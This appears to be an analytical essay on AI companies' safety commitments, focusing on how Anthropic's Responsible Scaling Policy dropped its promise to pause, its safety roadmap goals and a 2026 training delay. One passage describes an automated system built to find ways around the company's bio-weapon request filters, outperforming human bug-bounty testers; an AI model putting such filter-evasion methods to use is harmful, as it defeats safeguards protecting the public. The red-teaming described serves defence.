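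The wording of the promises caused much of the difficulty. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, without saying what that required. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. Without such reports, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has kept its promise or dropped it.

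### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has published much more about how one of its commitments changed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, dealt with dangers from models that did not exist yet. The company promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, it would have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, or pause until they were ready. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

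*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to the promise, contained in a footnote, grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards, which could happen in an ordinary commercial race. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

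Anthropic also made smaller changes to its requirements. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month in which it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated employees, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. Both arguments are plausible, but each change made a requirement easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

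Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shortens three entries from the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| If a model could | Anthropic alone will | The whole industry should |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
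| Replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with security that resists state-backed thieves |
| Automate AI research | Run ambitious security projects, monitor its own development work and publish the results | Make the same case for users backed by leading states and for malicious insiders |

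Anthropic writes of the right-hand column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also dropped its general promise to pause. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic judges whether either condition is met, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

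Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards. It replaced the promise with narrower ones, a published roadmap of safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and gives the company's reasons for going ahead.

Version 3.4 has been in force since July 8, 2026. The revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, which does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, but the company now shows the complete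 report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

### The reasons for the change

When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade governments or other companies to act.

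Second, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped they would help with the later safeguards, some of which it had always expected to be very hard for one company to provide. Third, some of those safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would undermine the policy's intent.

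Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, says he had argued for the change for about a year. By his account, if staff had found under the old policy that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to slow down or stop, so they were under strong pressure to find that it had not. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he worried that they might. He also saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves within about two years without a pause, possibly a very long one, or restrictions with a similar effect. He thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

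These reasons support two claims. The first is that Anthropic may be unable to build the safeguards alone, and the second is that it should not pause if it fails. The old promise was to have the safeguards *or* pause. Anthropic could still keep that promise if the first claim were true, because a company can nearly always stop training a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

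The case against the old promise depends on whether a pause would do more harm than good. Anthropic argues that if a cautious company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. This prediction about competitors could be right, but it is weaker evidence than a technical limit because it depends on how far ahead the others are, how long the pause lasts and whether anyone else pauses too.

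### Does a promise count if the company can rewrite it?

Critics of version 3 argue roughly as follows:

1. Outsiders most need a safety promise when keeping it would be expensive, because a company will often take cheap precautions anyway.
2. If a company can rewrite its promise once it sees the expense coming, the promise does not bind it at that time.
3. So the promise gives outsiders little protection when they most need it.

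In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He writes that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as a good argument.

A defender can answer that a promise may change a company's behaviour long before it would force a pause. Anthropic reports that it developed its filters against dangerous requests in order to comply with ASL-3. Those filters later became far cheaper to run, so work done to keep the promise helped make it easier to keep. Other companies adopted similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. Still, the defender's answer is a reasonable objection to the critics, who consider only the moment when a promise becomes hard to keep.

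A company that makes a promise years in advance may promise the wrong thing. Its staff might spend months on an impressive defence against an unlikely theft while neglecting more ordinary weaknesses. This is a good reason to review promises regularly, but it does not explain who should be able to change them. If the company alone decides, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a promise because the promise was a mistake or because keeping it was expensive.

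The argument about pressure on staff has a similar gap. Anyone who measures something has a reason to get the convenient answer when the other answer would have serious consequences. A restaurant owner would be tempted to pass a dirty kitchen, so cities send an inspector rather than let dirty restaurants stay open. Anthropic could in principle have kept the pause and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. It replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist even for the less demanding task of reviewing its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund respond that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them.

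Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favourably. They consider three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the danger from everyone else's models. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise and say so. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the change removed less protection than it seemed to.

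They also acknowledge the drawbacks of dropping the promise to pause. A company that has publicly made that promise attracts more scrutiny if it goes ahead without its safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by then, and some may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

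### Goals with dates and stated confidence

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a more modest way of telling the public what the company thinks it can do. It includes dates, a log of changes, and often how confident the company is of meeting a goal. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and promises only to try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it could not achieve it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording, so readers can compare the results with the original goals.

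Anthropic met one goal almost three months early. In February 2026 it set out to build a system that could find ways around its filters better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027, and it finished on October 6, 2026. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It needed one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. However, Anthropic graded its own result, and the comparison covered only the filters for biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons.

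Anthropic postponed another goal, which was to list the components of an extremely secure research environment by May 15, with an early estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the date to September 30 so that the same people could first work on more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks, a central part of the idea, were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic says it broadly met the new date, though it did less on physical security than planned. The postponement notice was useful because it came before the deadline and gave a new date, the work that took priority and a changed estimate of feasibility.

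The goal that Anthropic dropped concerned its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. By October 1, the company was to have a regular process for checking training data against the constitution, and to have thoroughly tested its own arguments that the models were safe. It retired the goal on October 19 with the work partly done. It had tried the training data check but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also tested its safety arguments, but "not as extensively" as it had intended. The company said it wanted to think more about which goals help most with alignment.

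The first reason is a good one, because people can learn that a safeguard adds little by trying it. The second is harder to tell apart from not finishing the work. Anthropic kept one promise in a slightly weaker form. It had said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the one it uses internally. Since July, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. The change is logged as a clarification, but it allows a longer delay.

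The log would be more useful if Anthropic gave its confidence in numbers, since "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 80%. If it gave ten goals an 80% chance each and met eight, outsiders would have some reason to trust its next estimate, whereas if it met four, they would know to discount it. They would also need to check how hard the goals were. One current goal, due on January 15, 2027, is hard to miss because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development or by explaining why it decided not to.

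### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in September, by contrast, followed an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", reasoning that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

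The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic postponed only one training run and continued the rest of its research.

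Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

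The stated purpose of the training delay was to improve security and alignment, not to put off dangerous capabilities, so a low estimate does not show that it failed. Six weeks could be long enough to fix an important weakness. To judge whether the delay succeeded, outsiders would need to know what standard the company set for starting the run and whether the company met it.

The delay is also evidence about the argument for version 3. Anthropic slowed down alone, with no promise forcing it to, and announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. This shows that it can withstand a short delay, but not that it could withstand the years of delay Karnofsky had in mind. A voluntary delay is also a poor substitute for a promise, because outsiders cannot predict whether the company will do the same again. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that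 Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it sets the company back in the short term, and sometimes does not.

### Five tests of a revision made in good faith

Outsiders cannot know whether an organisation that revises a promise is correcting an honest mistake or escaping a burden, but they can check what it did. The arguments over version 3 suggest five tests, which would apply equally well outside AI, for example to a housing agency.

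#### Did it give notice before the commitment would bind?

People can make other plans if they learn of a change early. An organisation that waits until it has to act will also find it harder to judge the promise fairly. Anthropic announced version 3 before it had reached the highest levels, and says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead.

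But Anthropic's models were close to a lower threshold. Under the old policy, a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. It published a risk report on the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed the threshold and took effect the day it was announced. Anthropic therefore passes this test for the most distant requirements, but not clearly for the nearest one.

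#### Is there evidence that the commitment was infeasible?

The organisation should show which part of the commitment it cannot keep, and why. RAND's finding is good outside evidence about the highest grade of security (SL5). However, version 3 also moved the grade below it, SL4, into the recommendations for the industry, and a finding that SL5 is impossible does not show that SL4 is too. For SL4, the public must rely mainly on the judgement of people at Anthropic. The company gives better evidence that its thresholds were ambiguous, because it describes the tests it ran and explains why they were inconclusive. For the pause itself, it offers a prediction about its competitors, with little data that others could check.

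#### Did it choose the nearest achievable substitute?

If an organisation cannot give people everything it promised, it should give them as much as it can. Risk Reports and the roadmap tell the public more than the old policy did, and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But providing information is very different from promising to stop. Williams and Freund suggest closer substitutes, such as minimum spending on the safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised that, whenever its safeguards fell behind, it would delay for a fixed period, say six weeks, and publish its reasons before continuing. The November delay has since shown that it can wait that long.

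#### Did anyone outside review the change?

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust offers some independence, but the rules do not require anyone outside the company's own structure to review the changes. They require an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy with a list of changes, which allowed outsiders to analyse version 3. It also commissions a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures, and has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. These are improvements, but they concern how Anthropic follows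 the policy rather than whether it may weaken it.

#### What did it do for those who had relied on the promise?

The housing agency could write to everyone who had received an incomplete letter, send the missing reasons and reopen the appeal period. It is less obvious who relied on Anthropic's promise. Some employees probably did, since Amodei says many joined because of the company's responsible practices. So did people who defended the company in public, and perhaps policymakers who thought the industry would restrain itself. Karnofsky accepted Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The company's announcement explains the change in detail but does not apologise for that impression or offer anything to people who had acted on it. Anthropic could at least have written to the officials it had described the old policy to, and let employees who had joined because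 of that policy leave on good terms.

Most of the people the promise was meant to protect are members of the public who have never heard of it. If a model that the company should have delayed causes a catastrophe, no apology or payment will undo the harm. For a promise of this kind, redress cannot make up for failing the other tests, so the company has more reason to let someone outside it examine a weaker promise before that promise takes effect.
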